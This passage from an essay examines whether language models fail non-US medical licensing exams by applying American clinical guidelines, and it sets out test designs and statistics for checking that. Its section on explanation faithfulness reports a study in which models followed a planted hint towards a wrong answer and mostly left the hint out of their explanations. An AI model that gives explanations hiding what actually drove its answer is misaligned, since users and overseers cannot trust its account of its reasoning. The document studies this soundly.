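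The scores by subject don't suggest that national rules were the main obstacle. Of the 200 questions on the graduates' exam, 25 cover medical law and ethics, medical certificates or public health, and many of these must be local-only items. Yet on the 72 specialist exams, models scored well in public health, among other subjects. They did worst in dentistry, especially orthodontics. These exams differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

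### Britain: treatment is harder than diagnosis

British exams are a useful test because the questions and the local guidelines are both in English, so the errors can't be due to language. But neither of two British studies looked into why the models' answers were wrong.

An older study, *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice* (Thirunavukarasu, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 674 practice questions for the Applied Knowledge Test, which British doctors must pass to become GPs. ChatGPT answered 60% correctly, below the recent average pass mark of about 70%.

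The model scored below 50% in five subjects, but these scores are not evidence of American influence. The low scores in leadership and management and in metabolic problems and endocrinology could hint at it, because questions on managing a practice often depend on the rules of the National Health Service (NHS), and endocrinology includes diabetes, where British and American advice on treatment differs. However, the model also scored below 50% on end-of-life care and on children and young people, and most subjects had only a few dozen questions at most.

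In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, Casals-Farre, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in June 2023 on 191 questions from the Medical Schools Council's practice papers. It answered 168 correctly. In the practice paper examined at the start, about one item in eight linked to NICE guidance. If GPT-4's 23 errors were spread evenly, only about three would be on such items.

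When the team asked the questions without the answer options, GPT-4 gave a single correct answer to 84% of those on diagnosis but only 51% of those on management (what to do for the patient). The Swiss study, which included the options, also found better results on diagnosis, with its five models averaging 81% on diagnosis and 70% on treatment. This difference would be expected if models had learned another country's guidelines, because countries disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis.

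There are simpler explanations, though. Casals-Farre and colleagues point out that treatments change as research advances, while the signs of a disease stay much the same, so a model's training data go out of date faster on treatment. They add that guidelines vary even between NHS trusts, which run British hospitals. Treatment questions may also be harder in every country, and neither study included American questions for comparison.

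Most of the British gap also comes from responses in which GPT-4 named the correct answer along with others, which the team counted as "indeterminate". This happened on 33% of the management questions. GPT-4 gave no correct answer on 16% of management questions and 9% of diagnosis questions. In the indeterminate cases, it evidently could identify the British answer, or at least did not rule it out.

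GPT-4 answered eight other questions correctly without options but incorrectly with them. A distractor that matches American practice could cause this, but so could any other tempting distractor. The paper doesn't describe the eight questions.

### Africa: a gap against American questions

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a larger project, compared African and American questions directly. The team collected more than 15,000 questions in English, mostly from African contributors, whom they asked to use only African sources and avoid American exam material. About 3,900 are multiple-choice exam questions from medical school professors in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa.

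GPT-4o answered 88.1% of questions correctly on MedQA, which is based on the American licensing exam, but only 79.3% of the African professors' questions. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect a bias in the training data. They give plausible examples of how medicine differs in Africa: cancer patients often see a doctor later in the disease, rashes look different on dark skin, and some drugs and tests are unavailable.

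But the gap is not evidence that the models followed American practice, because nobody checked which wrong options they chose and because the gap varies across models. It was 5.6 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Eight of the 29 models did better on the African questions, some only slightly.

The two sets of questions also differ in ways unrelated to national practice. The American questions have four options and most of the African ones have five, so guessing succeeds less often on the African set. MedQA has been public for years, and models may have seen its questions during training. The mix of subjects also differs, which seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o scored 87% on the Kenyan questions, almost the same as on the American ones, but 73% on the Nigerian and 70% on the South African. All 54 South African questions were on paediatrics, on which the models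 generally did poorly.

Models did better on questions that mention an African place, such as Uganda in a patient's travel history, than on those that don't. Olatunji and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. Trainees wrote most of these questions and may have written easier ones than the professors did. The place name can also be a clue, since a fever after a trip to Uganda suggests malaria, or it might work like a country prompt and make the model more likely to apply local practice. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same questions with and without the place name.

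Clinicians' ratings give another reason to doubt that local knowledge was the main difficulty. The clinicians rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a model or a person had written it, and noted whether the question required African expertise. GPT-4o averaged 4.72 overall and 4.76 on the questions that required this expertise. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged slightly less on those questions than overall (4.60 compared with 4.69), and so did the human experts (4.59 compared with 4.63).

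### Canada, Peru, Taiwan and elsewhere

Canadian exams are a promising place to look for errors that follow US practice, because they are available in English and some Canadian screening advice differs from American advice. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommends colorectal screening from age 50, while US guidance starts at 45. For *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a test for family medicine trainees in Toronto in April 2023. They recorded a root cause for every wrong answer, but a root cause alone doesn't show whether the answer followed US practice.

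*Performance of ChatGPT on the Peruvian National Licensing Medical Examination* tested whether questions that require Peruvian knowledge were more likely to produce errors. GPT-4 answered 86% of the 180 questions from the 2022 exam correctly. The researchers also asked the missed questions again with a role or some context added to the prompt. A corrected answer could mean that the model had learned a local rule but not applied it the first time. However, answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. In the British GP study, ChatGPT changed its answer to 17% of the questions between two identical runs.

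*Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations* is of limited use for finding errors that match American practice, because few American guidelines cover traditional Chinese medicine. However, one reviewer in the study found that 46 of GPT-4's 267 wrong answers came with a correct explanation, and 69 of its 209 right answers came with an incorrect one. Reviewers who infer the cause of an error from the model's explanation, as the Swiss and Brazilian teams did, may therefore be misled quite often.

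None of these studies documents a model wrongly following American guidance on BCG or on the age to start screening. It is unclear whether error analyses from India, South Korea, Australia or Spain contain such an error. India would be a good place to check because its rules on BCG and latent tuberculosis differ from the American ones, and MedMCQA, a public collection of Indian exam questions, has about 193,000 items.

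The table compares the main studies with two of the error analyses described earlier, by Tanaka and colleagues in Japan and Zhou and colleagues in China. A zero in the last column means nobody has shown a match, though there may have been some.

| Exam | Model | Errors inspected for cause | Tied to national practice | Shown to match US practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, licensing practice questions | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | Between 1 and 8 | 1, probably by coincidence |
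| Brazil, ENAMED 2026 | Ten models | 5 shared errors, one of them due to the key | 1 | 0 |
| Poland, licensing and specialist exams | 16 models | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Britain, GP Applied Knowledge Test | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Britain, licensing practice papers | GPT-4 | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Africa, AfriMed-QA | 30 models | None | Not examined | Not examined |
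| Japan, 2023 licensing exam | GPT-4 | 56 | 17 | 0 |
| China, radiation oncology mock exams | GPT-5 | 76 | 49, of which 16 concern statistics | 0 |

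## Does the model lack the local rule, or know it and not use it?

In the imaging experiment described earlier, models seem to have lacked the local rule more often than they knew it but didn't use it. The cases were not exam items, so this is only indirect evidence about exams. A direct test is simple to describe and would be inexpensive to run.

### How to test a model on one item

The test gives a model the same divergent item several times, with more help each time. In the invented British item about the man with a reading of 134/84, for example, the key is "no hypertension" and the American answer is "stage 1 hypertension".

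1. Give the model the item with a neutral prompt. If it chooses the American answer, continue.
2. Name the country: "Answer according to British practice."
3. Name the guideline: "Answer according to NICE's guideline on hypertension in adults."
4. Supply the passage of that guideline that contains the threshold of 140/90.
5. Separately, without the item, ask for the British cut-off for hypertension and then for the American one.

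Each prompt needs a new session, because a model can repeat "140/90" if it has already appeared in the conversation. The questions in step 5 should also be open-ended, because a model might pick the British threshold from a list without being able to recall it.

Asking the model for both countries' cut-offs shows what kind of error it made. If it gives 130/80 for both Britain and the United States, it has probably applied the American rule to both. If it gives 130/80 for Britain and 140/90 for the United States, it has swapped the two cut-offs. If both answers are wrong in some other way, it may have chosen "stage 1 hypertension" for some other reason.

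A researcher needs several answers per prompt, because answers vary between identical runs and some errors would disappear even if the prompt stayed the same. With ten runs per prompt, the researcher could see whether naming Britain raised the number of correct answers from one to nine or only from four to five.

Testers can also try a sentence that names no country, such as "Read the question carefully". If this corrects the answer as often as "Answer according to British practice", naming Britain probably wasn't what corrected it. Testers can also name the United States. A model that has learned both rules and can apply them should choose "stage 1 hypertension" for the United States and "no hypertension" for Britain.

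### What each pattern of answers implies

The table applies to a model that gives the American answer to the neutral prompt in most runs.

| First prompt that leads to the local answer | Local rule when asked for it | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Country named | Correct | Unused local rule |
| Country named | Wrong | A guess, or a rule that the model can recognize but not recall |
| Guideline named | Correct | Unused local rule that the model connects with the guideline more than with the country |
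| Text supplied | Another country's rule | Missing local rule |
| Text supplied | Correct | Unused local rule that a short instruction doesn't bring out, or a reasoning error that the text prevents |
| None | Correct or wrong | Reasoning error, difficulty using the text, or a fault in the item or its key |

The second row is there because a country's name can give away the answer. The blood pressure item has only two plausible options, so a model might guess from the word "British" that the American one is wrong. It would then choose the correct answer without knowing the British cut-off.

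A correct answer after the model has read the guideline is weak evidence that it lacked the rule, since a model that had already learned the rule would also answer correctly. It suggests a missing rule only if, before reading the guideline, the model failed even when the prompt named the country and the guideline, and could not state the rule when asked.

If the text doesn't help either, someone has to read the model's answer and the exam item. The model may have misread 134 as 143, or relied on what it learned in training instead of the passage. The passage may also be ambiguous, or the answer key may follow an older edition.

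### Thirty imaging cases

Bazerbachi and colleagues ran part of this test on their imaging cases. In each case, an American guideline and one from elsewhere disagreed about whether to scan the patient, which type of scan to use, when to do it or which technical settings to choose. For acute stroke, for example, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI. The models had to propose a scan without being given a list of options.

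The researchers first gave each model the case alone, in English and in French. They then asked about each case twice more, once naming the American guideline and once the other one. Finally, they repeated these questions with web search switched on, and again with the whole guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows the number of cases out of 30.

| Prompt | Answer counted | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
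|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case alone, in English | Follows the American guideline | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Case alone, in French | Follows the American guideline | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| American guideline named | Follows it | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Other guideline named | Follows it | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Other guideline named, with web search | Follows it | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Other guideline named and attached | Follows it | 27 | 24 | 26 |

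According to the paper's abstract, the full text brought all the models above 90%, but the last row shows lower results for non-American guidelines.

Given only the guideline's name, o3 followed the non-American guideline in 11 cases, compared with 27 when it was given the text. So at least 16 cases changed from wrong to right. The minimum is 15 for Mistral Large and 17 for DeepSeek R1. As a rough estimate, then, the models behaved as if they lacked the local rule in about half the cases or more.

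Failure to use a known rule seems to have been less common. Naming the guideline in the prompt corrected at most 11 answers for o3 and 9 for each of the other two models. In these cases, the model probably knew the rule but did not apply it until the prompt named the guideline.

In three to six cases, depending on the model, the answer was still wrong with the guideline attached. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that the websites may have converted the PDFs badly, or that the models could not find the relevant sentence in a long document. A wrong answer with the guideline attached is therefore not necessarily a reasoning error.

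The models followed a named American guideline in 23 to 26 cases, but they could have scored just as well by ignoring the name, because they gave the American answer in 27 cases when the prompt named no guideline. The gap between 23–26 and 9–11 therefore probably overstates how much better they knew the American guidelines.

With French prompts, the number of American answers fell by only one to three. If the models had learned French practice and only needed a reminder of the country, the French prompts might have led them to use it, so the small drop fits with the models lacking the local rules. The test is weak, though, because some of the conflicting guidelines were British, Canadian or European, and a question in French does not signal that a British guideline applies.

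Bazerbachi and colleagues later tested Google's MedGemma 1.5, a much smaller model made for medical text and images. Given only the case in English, it gave the American answer 19 times and never gave the other guideline's answer. The remaining 11 answers followed neither guideline, so it often lacked more than the local rule. It followed a named American guideline in 15 cases and a named non-American one in 1. Medical training did not remove the preference for American guidelines, although the model's small size makes it hard to compare with the other three.

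### How weak is the inference?

The team never tried a prompt that named only the country, and never asked the models to state the rules. Both steps would have made the cause clearer. A model might know that French hospitals use MRI early in stroke without knowing the title of the French guideline that recommends it. It would then fail when the prompt named the guideline, but might succeed if the prompt mentioned France. By the definition used here, such a model knows the local rule and doesn't use it, but in this experiment it would appear to lack the rule.

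The researchers also switched from the developers' APIs, which they used for prompts that only named a guideline, to the public chat websites for web search and attached documents. The websites may add their own instructions or use different settings, so some of the improvement could have come from the switch.

With only 30 cases, DeepSeek R1's 9 correct answers are consistent with a true rate between 17% and 48%. The researchers also chose situations in one specialty where guidelines conflict, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a model lacks the local rule on a whole exam. Missing rules might matter less on an exam, because a model that cannot recall the right scan might still recognize it among five options.

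I still expect most of these errors to come from missing rules. The increase from about 10 correct answers to about 26 is large and appears in all three models. But the title problem alone could move several cases from one group to the other.

### Can models connect a rule with its guideline?

Models are much better at recognizing a recommendation than at naming the guideline it comes from. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* introduces CPGBench, a collection of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The guidelines come from nine countries and regions, including Japan, the Chinese Mainland, Britain and the United States, and from two international organizations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient that advice.

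The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In the first test, a model read the whole conversation, listed the recommendations in it and gave the title of the guideline behind each one. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the doctor gave the advice, and the model wrote the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o judged the answers in both tests.

| | Found the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the advice itself |
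|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Range for all eight models | 71.1–89.6% | 3.6–29.7% | 21.8–63.2% |

DeepSeek R1 was also in the imaging experiment, where it followed only 9 of 30 named non-American guidelines. Its 13.2% score for titles on CPGBench makes it more plausible that it knew some of those rules but did not connect them with the names. However, CPGBench tests whether a model can name the title when given a rule, while the imaging prompts required the reverse.

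The title test is also strict, so a model that knows which organization issued a rule can still fail. The judge's instructions count "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" as wrong because it leaves out "Delivery of Colposcopy Services". Most of the models did better on British, American and World Health Organization titles than on those from other places. Failure on a prompt that names a NICE guideline is therefore better evidence of a missing rule than failure on one that names a less familiar Japanese guideline.

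In the first test, the conversation the model reads already contains the recommendation, so a careful reader could find it without having known it before. The first column therefore measures recognition, and a model may recognize advice it could not have recalled. The paper instead describes the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. If that were right, it would be very common for models to know rules they don't use.

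The last column is also an imperfect measure of applied knowledge. The model can lose a point when a doctor's next reply could reasonably deal with something else, and it can gain one without knowing the guideline. The researchers read 20 replies by GPT-4o to cases based on guidelines newer than the model, and found several reasons its replies could still match those guidelines. Some recommendations had been in earlier editions, and others needed little more than common sense.

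The judge was also sometimes lenient. One guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer, and the judge accepted a reply that mentioned only immunotherapy in general. On a divergent item, a judge like this could miss the difference between the American drug and the local one.

### When the prompt already names the country

Bergamaschi and colleagues named the country in every prompt, so their study begins at step 2 of the test. They had a language model write the 731 pairs of cases from differences between the two editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, such as their disagreement about statins in diabetes. They instructed it to put the patient's values between the two editions' thresholds where possible, so that the answer would depend on the regional rule.

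Seven Gemini models then wrote a diagnosis and a treatment plan for each case. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the plans from 1 to 4, and only a 4 counted as following the guideline. The table shows averages for the seven models. The study reports the two percentages with the matching edition and the size of the changes, and the other percentages were calculated from these by subtraction.

| Help given | American cases | International cases | Gap in percentage points |
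|---|---|---|---|
| Country named | About 69% | About 58% | 11.1 |
| Country named, with web search | About 69% | About 62% | About 6.5 |
| Country named, with the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

On the international cases, the models failed about 42% of the time although they were given the patient's country. The matching edition corrected a little under half of these failures. This fits a missing rule, but some of these failures could also involve rules that the models had learned but needed more than a country's name to apply.

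The matching edition also raised scores on the American cases by about 13 points, so Gemini evidently lacked or failed to apply many American rules too. The text therefore narrowed the disadvantage on international cases by only about 6 points. A study that tested only the international cases would have made the problem of foreign rules look three times as large.

The remaining gap of 5.4 points is harder to explain. The international cases may have been harder, or the models may have still applied American rules despite the text. The gap largely closed for most of the Flash models, so the smaller Flash Lite models probably account for much of it.

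The researchers also supplied the wrong edition, for example the American one for a patient in Britain. Every model then scored lower than it had with no text, on both American and international cases. In some cases, the models must therefore have known the correct local rule and used it until they were given the wrong edition. The prompt gave them some reason to follow that edition, because it introduced the text as "the relevant clinical guideline".

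Several features of the study limit what it can show about exams:

- All seven models were Gemini Flash or Flash Lite models, and Gemini also found the differences, wrote the cases and graded the answers. Any habit that these models share could have affected every stage.
- The grader agreed exactly with doctors on 89% of 200 plans, but those came from the main set of American cases. Nobody checked its grades on the regional pairs.
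- The international editions combine guidelines from several countries, including the United States, so they do not represent the practice of any one country.
- There was no neutral prompt. The study cannot show how many errors the country's name had already prevented, which is the number needed to estimate how often rules go unused.

The publisher's licence also prevents the team from releasing the cases, so other researchers cannot regrade them.

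### Web search and supplied guidelines as remedies

Web search helped in both experiments, but by different amounts. In the imaging cases, it more than doubled the number of correct answers that o3 and Mistral Large gave for non-American guidelines. DeepSeek R1 gained only six correct answers, which Bazerbachi and colleagues do not count as an improvement, presumably because chance could explain it. In the Gemini study, search added only 4.2 points on international cases.

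One likely reason is that the imaging prompts named the guideline, which gave the models a title to search for. The Gemini models had only the case and the country. They wrote all their search queries at once, received the top two results for each and could not search again. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that such a search can miss recent changes or return American and older pages alongside the right one. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but adding the guideline's name to a prompt is easy.

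Attaching the guideline worked better than search in both studies. Attaching only the relevant section may work better than attaching the whole document. On the main set of American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guideline 83.1% of the time without help, 92.4% with the full text and 96.2% with only the relevant section. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 71.6%, 77.5% and 86.1%.

A long guideline contains rules for many other patients, which can distract a model. In one case, an older patient in hospital had a dangerously high sodium level and confusion or similar neurological changes. The model ordered an urgent brain scan when given only the relevant section. When given the full guideline, much of which was about calculating fluids, it treated the sodium level but left out the scan. Step 4 of the test should therefore use only the passage with the rule, because a model that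 fails with a hundred pages attached may simply not have found the threshold.

In a hospital, a person or a system must first choose the right passage. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick up to five guidelines from a list of 354 titles, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases. This is fairly encouraging, because countries disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. However, all the titles were from the American edition, so the model never had to choose between two countries' guidelines on the same disease. The results with the wrong edition suggest that choosing the wrong country's guideline could be worse than supplying none.

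Bazerbachi and colleagues also mention retraining models on pairs of decisions, each containing a correct local decision and an incorrect American one. This might help a model that has learned both rules but defaults to the American one. They did not test it, and the training pairs would need updating whenever a guideline changed.

### What researchers have tried on exam items

None of the exam studies described earlier ran the whole test, though other teams may have. Most used a single set of instructions. The Japanese studies used nearly neutral prompts, while the radiation oncology study in China used only a prompt that asked for Chinese practice. Neither design shows how much difference naming the country makes.

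The Peruvian team came closest, by asking GPT-4 its missed questions again with a changed prompt. But the answer to a missed question can only stay wrong or become right, so random variation alone will make the second prompt seem to help. Researchers can avoid this by testing every prompt on all the questions.

A full test on exam items would need little computing. If researchers ran 60 divergent items ten times with each of four prompts, a model would give 2,400 short answers. It would also answer 120 questions about the local and American rules, which researchers could repeat too. Finding the 60 items would be most of the work. A single exam is unlikely to contain that many, so a team would probably have to combine several years of exams and have clinicians check each item against the guidelines in force at the time.

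## How is a match with American practice told from coincidence?

A single answer that matches American practice is weak evidence that the model followed it. If one of the four wrong options on a five-option question matches American practice, a model picking at random among those four would choose it a quarter of the time. Researchers learn more from a set of questions on which American practice differs from that of the exam's country, because they can compare the number of matches with the number expected from a model with no leaning towards American practice.

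### Twelve matches in sixteen errors

Suppose a model answers 40 questions from a Polish exam on which Polish and American practice differ. Each question has five options, and one of the four wrong options matches American practice. The model gets 16 questions wrong and chooses the American option in 12 of them. If its errors were random, it would choose that option in about 4.

The binomial calculation gives the probability of 12 or more matches by luck. Each error has a 0.25 probability of matching and a 0.75 probability of not matching, so the probability that the first 12 errors match and the last 4 don't is 0.25¹² × 0.75⁴, or about 0.00000002. There are 1,820 ways to choose which 12 of the 16 errors match, so the probability of exactly 12 matches is about 0.000034. Adding the much smaller probabilities of 13, 14, 15 and 16 matches gives roughly 0.00004, or 1 in 26,000.

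This result rules out only random choice, which nobody would expect of a model. Examiners write distractors to tempt people, and some distractors are more tempting than others. The rules for Polish question writers, Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych's *Warunki, jakie powinny spełniać pytania testowe*, allow a distractor to be partly true. If Polish candidates who get these items wrong choose the US-matching distractor half the time, 12 matches are much less surprising.

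| How often a wrong answer matches without American influence | Expected matches in 16 errors | Probability of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (random choice) | 4 | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 0.17 |

A value of 0.04 in the last column means that a model whose errors were distributed like the candidates' would produce 12 or more matches in 4% of such tests. It is not the probability that the matches are a coincidence.

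Twelve of the 16 errors match American practice, compared with the eight expected if they were all like the candidates' errors. The best estimate is that eight errors followed American practice, rather than the four found by subtracting 8 from 12. All eight would match, and if the other eight were like the candidates' errors, four of those would match too, for a total of 12. Sixteen errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the calculation can't identify which eight of the 12 followed American practice.

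### Items that share a guideline

The binomial formula treats the errors as independent, but errors on items that share a guideline usually aren't. A model that tends to recommend early treatment, for whatever reason, would choose the US-matching option on one blood pressure item after another, because the American thresholds are lower.

In the extreme case, the 16 errors come from four guidelines with four items each, and the four answers on a guideline either all match American practice or all fail to match. The 12 matches are then three guidelines out of four. If the chance of a coincidental match is 25%, the probability of three or more is 0.05, compared with 0.00004 for 12 or more matches among 16 independent errors. If the chance is 50%, the probability is 0.31, which is too high to be evidence against coincidence.

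Real exams fall between these extremes. A simple precaution is to do the calculation twice, once with every item and once with a single item from each guideline, and report both results.

### What local candidates choose

Researchers can replace the 25% with a realistic rate only if they know which wrong options people chose. Poland is one country where these figures exist. Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023) collected 874 questions from five sittings of its final exam for medical graduates, from spring 2021 to spring 2023, for *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* About 8,000 people take each sitting, and the dataset records the percentage who chose each option. Candidates average 82%, so a typical question has about 1,400 wrong answers.

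The rate for an item is the share of candidates who chose the US-matching distractor, divided by the share who chose any wrong option. If 70% chose the correct answer, 18% the US-matching distractor and 12% another wrong option, the rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The expected number of matches is the sum of the rates for all the items the model got wrong. The simple binomial formula no longer applies when each item has its own rate, but a short computer simulation can replace it.

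Many candidates sometimes share the same mistaken belief. In comments on an internal medicine exam, Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych reports that 87% of candidates thought reactions to X-ray contrast agents were more common in people with asthma. According to the centre, such reactions are about as common in these patients as in others, though they can be more severe. A model that made this mistake would be answering as most Polish doctors who sat the exam did, so a match with some foreign guideline would be little evidence that the model had followed it.

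Bean and colleagues compared which questions models and people missed, not which wrong options they chose. They suggest that in one subject, medical jurisprudence, models may have learned the laws of other countries, particularly the United States. The 31 questions on this subject weren't unusually hard for human candidates, who averaged 84% on them, slightly more than on the whole exam. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 58% on them, compared with 75% overall. But many questions on Polish law must be local-only items, and the team did not check the wrong answers against American law.

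The human rates are also an imperfect baseline. Candidates can study many of the questions in advance in Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych's *Database of questions for the Medical Final Examination (LEK)*, so the wrong answers come disproportionately from people who did not. Some candidates may also have learned from American textbooks, in which case a comparison with the human rates would understate the American influence on the model's answers.

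Candidates for Polish specialist exams can't see the questions beforehand. The exam centre publishes each candidate's answers anonymously, but these data are harder to use. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, found that each exam has two versions with different question numbers, and that the centre publishes only one. They kept an exam only if at least two of their questions came from it and the correct letters agreed on all of them. This left 376 text-only questions with about 30 candidates each. At 70% correct, each question has about nine wrong answers, too few to show how errors divide among four distractors.

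Their tests of models are another reason to distrust the 25%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, saw only the options of text-only questions, it chose the correct answer 42.9% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If the wording of the options alone can lead a model to the correct answer, it can probably also make some wrong options more attractive than others.

### Comparison items and repeated runs

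Researchers can also compare the divergent items with non-divergent ones of similar difficulty from the same exam and subject. If the model misses 16 of 40 divergent items but 6 of 40 comparison items, the conflict between guidelines may account for about ten of the 16 errors. If it misses 15 of the comparison items, the conflict probably makes little difference to its score.

Polish exam statistics help with the matching. Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych calculates an item's difficulty as the share of correct answers among the best and worst 27% of candidates combined. It also calculates how strongly choosing each option correlates with a candidate's total score. Two items can be equally difficult for different reasons. For example, weak candidates may guess on one, while a single distractor misleads strong candidates on the other. The second kind of item is a better match for a divergent item.

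This matching is imperfect because models and people find different questions hard. In Bean and colleagues' data, the correlation between a model's result on a question and the candidates' average score on it was only 0.20 to 0.29 for the seven main models.

Comparison items have no distractor that matches US practice, but they do have one that people favour. If the model picks that distractor in about three-quarters of its errors on these items, 12 matches out of 16 on the divergent items may be coincidence.

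On American exam questions, where following an American guideline could not explain its errors, an older GPT-4 still tended to choose the most plausible wrong answer. In *To Err is Human, How About Medical Large Language Models?*, Yim, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked a doctor to name the next best option on each of 200 questions, then excluded some questions as unusable. When GPT-4 was wrong, it chose that option 67.6% of the time, or in about 23 of 34 errors. One doctor's judgment is a poor substitute for the answers of thousands of candidates, since two doctors who tried the same task on 25 questions agreed on only 40% of them. Even so, the result is far above the 25% expected from random errors.

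Repeated runs show whether a model gives a US-matching answer consistently or only occasionally. In five identical runs, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 89.6% of Yim and colleagues' questions. Their accuracy figures imply that about two-thirds of its wrong answers were on these questions. The rest were on questions where its answer varied, so a US-matching error in one run might not appear in the next.

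The order of the options should change between runs. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues found signs that models lean towards whichever letter the prompt uses as its sample answer. If the sample answer is "C" and the wrong option that matches US practice is also C, a model may choose it because of the letter and appear to favour American practice.

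Ten runs of 16 items don't count as 160 errors in the binomial calculation, because there are still only 16 questions. A researcher could instead count an item as a match if the model chose the US-matching option in at least eight of the ten runs, and apply the same rule to the comparison items and their most often chosen distractors.

### Does a cited guideline prove the cause?

Suppose the model explains its answer by writing that stage 1 hypertension begins at 130/80 under the American guideline. This supports attributing the error to American practice, because it shows that the model can produce the American rule and makes it less likely that the model misread a number. But the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which persuades readers, from a faithful one,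 which reflects how the model reached its answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning steps they give. They used ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 American exam questions. Each model explained its answer in up to five steps and quoted the part of the question behind each step. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This probably understates how much the steps matter, because a question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one leaves the others.

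Another of their experiments is more relevant to guidelines because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer. They added a sentence to each question saying that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did so about half the time. A model could similarly follow American practice without citing an American guideline, so a count based only on citations could miss such errors.

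In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test of six models on 150 American questions, removing, one at a time, the clinical concepts that each model cited. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases overall, and in 39.8% of cases where the original answer was wrong. Explanations of errors might therefore be somewhat more informative than explanations of correct answers. However, part of the difference may arise because models' answers tend to be less stable on questions they get wrong, so some would have changed whatever the researchers removed.

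The same problem complicates another of their findings, that answers a model gave more consistently over ten runs depended less on the cited concepts. Still, a stable answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. None of these experiments tested cited guidelines or used exams from outside the United States, so the percentages don't show how often a cited American guideline is the real cause.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that checking an explanation's faithfulness requires an intervention, in which researchers change something and see whether the answer changes. Reading the explanation more carefully is therefore not enough.

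This is easy to do with items about thresholds. In the invented British item, the patient's reading could be changed from 134/84 to 128/78, which is below both the American and British cut-offs for hypertension. If the model answers "no hypertension" at 128/78 but "stage 1 hypertension" at 134/84, its answer depends on a threshold close to the American one, whatever explanation it gives. If it answers "stage 1" at both readings, the American cut-off isn't a good explanation. Comparing prompts that name different countries, as described earlier, is another intervention.

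### What agreement between raters can show

Most teams will still need people to judge what caused the errors. Two raters should label the errors separately, and Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

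Suppose two raters read 50 wrong answers and label the cause of each as "American practice" or "other". The table shows two possible outcomes. In both, the raters disagree on ten answers, and each rater chose "American practice" for five of those ten.

| | Both say "American practice" | Both say "other" | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label common | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
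| Label rare | 2 | 38 | 80% | 76% | 0.17 |

In the first row, each rater labels half of the answers "American practice". By chance, both would choose that label for a quarter of the answers (0.5 × 0.5) and "other" for another quarter, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

In the second row, each rater uses the label for only 7 of the 50 answers, so they would agree on "other" most of the time even if they assigned labels at random at that rate. Errors that follow American practice may well be rare, in which case 80% agreement would be little evidence that raters agree on which errors those are.

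Kappa also depends on who counts as a rater. Lasik and colleagues asked six medical experts to judge whether models' written answers to Polish exam questions were correct. After the team removed one expert as an outlier, agreement was 0.921 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The removal may have been justified, but leaving out the person who disagrees most nearly always raises kappa.

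The experts and a language model judged the same 743 answers. The model accepted 270, and the experts accepted 220. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.649, which corresponds to about 84% raw agreement. A language model is therefore a risky replacement for a second human rater.

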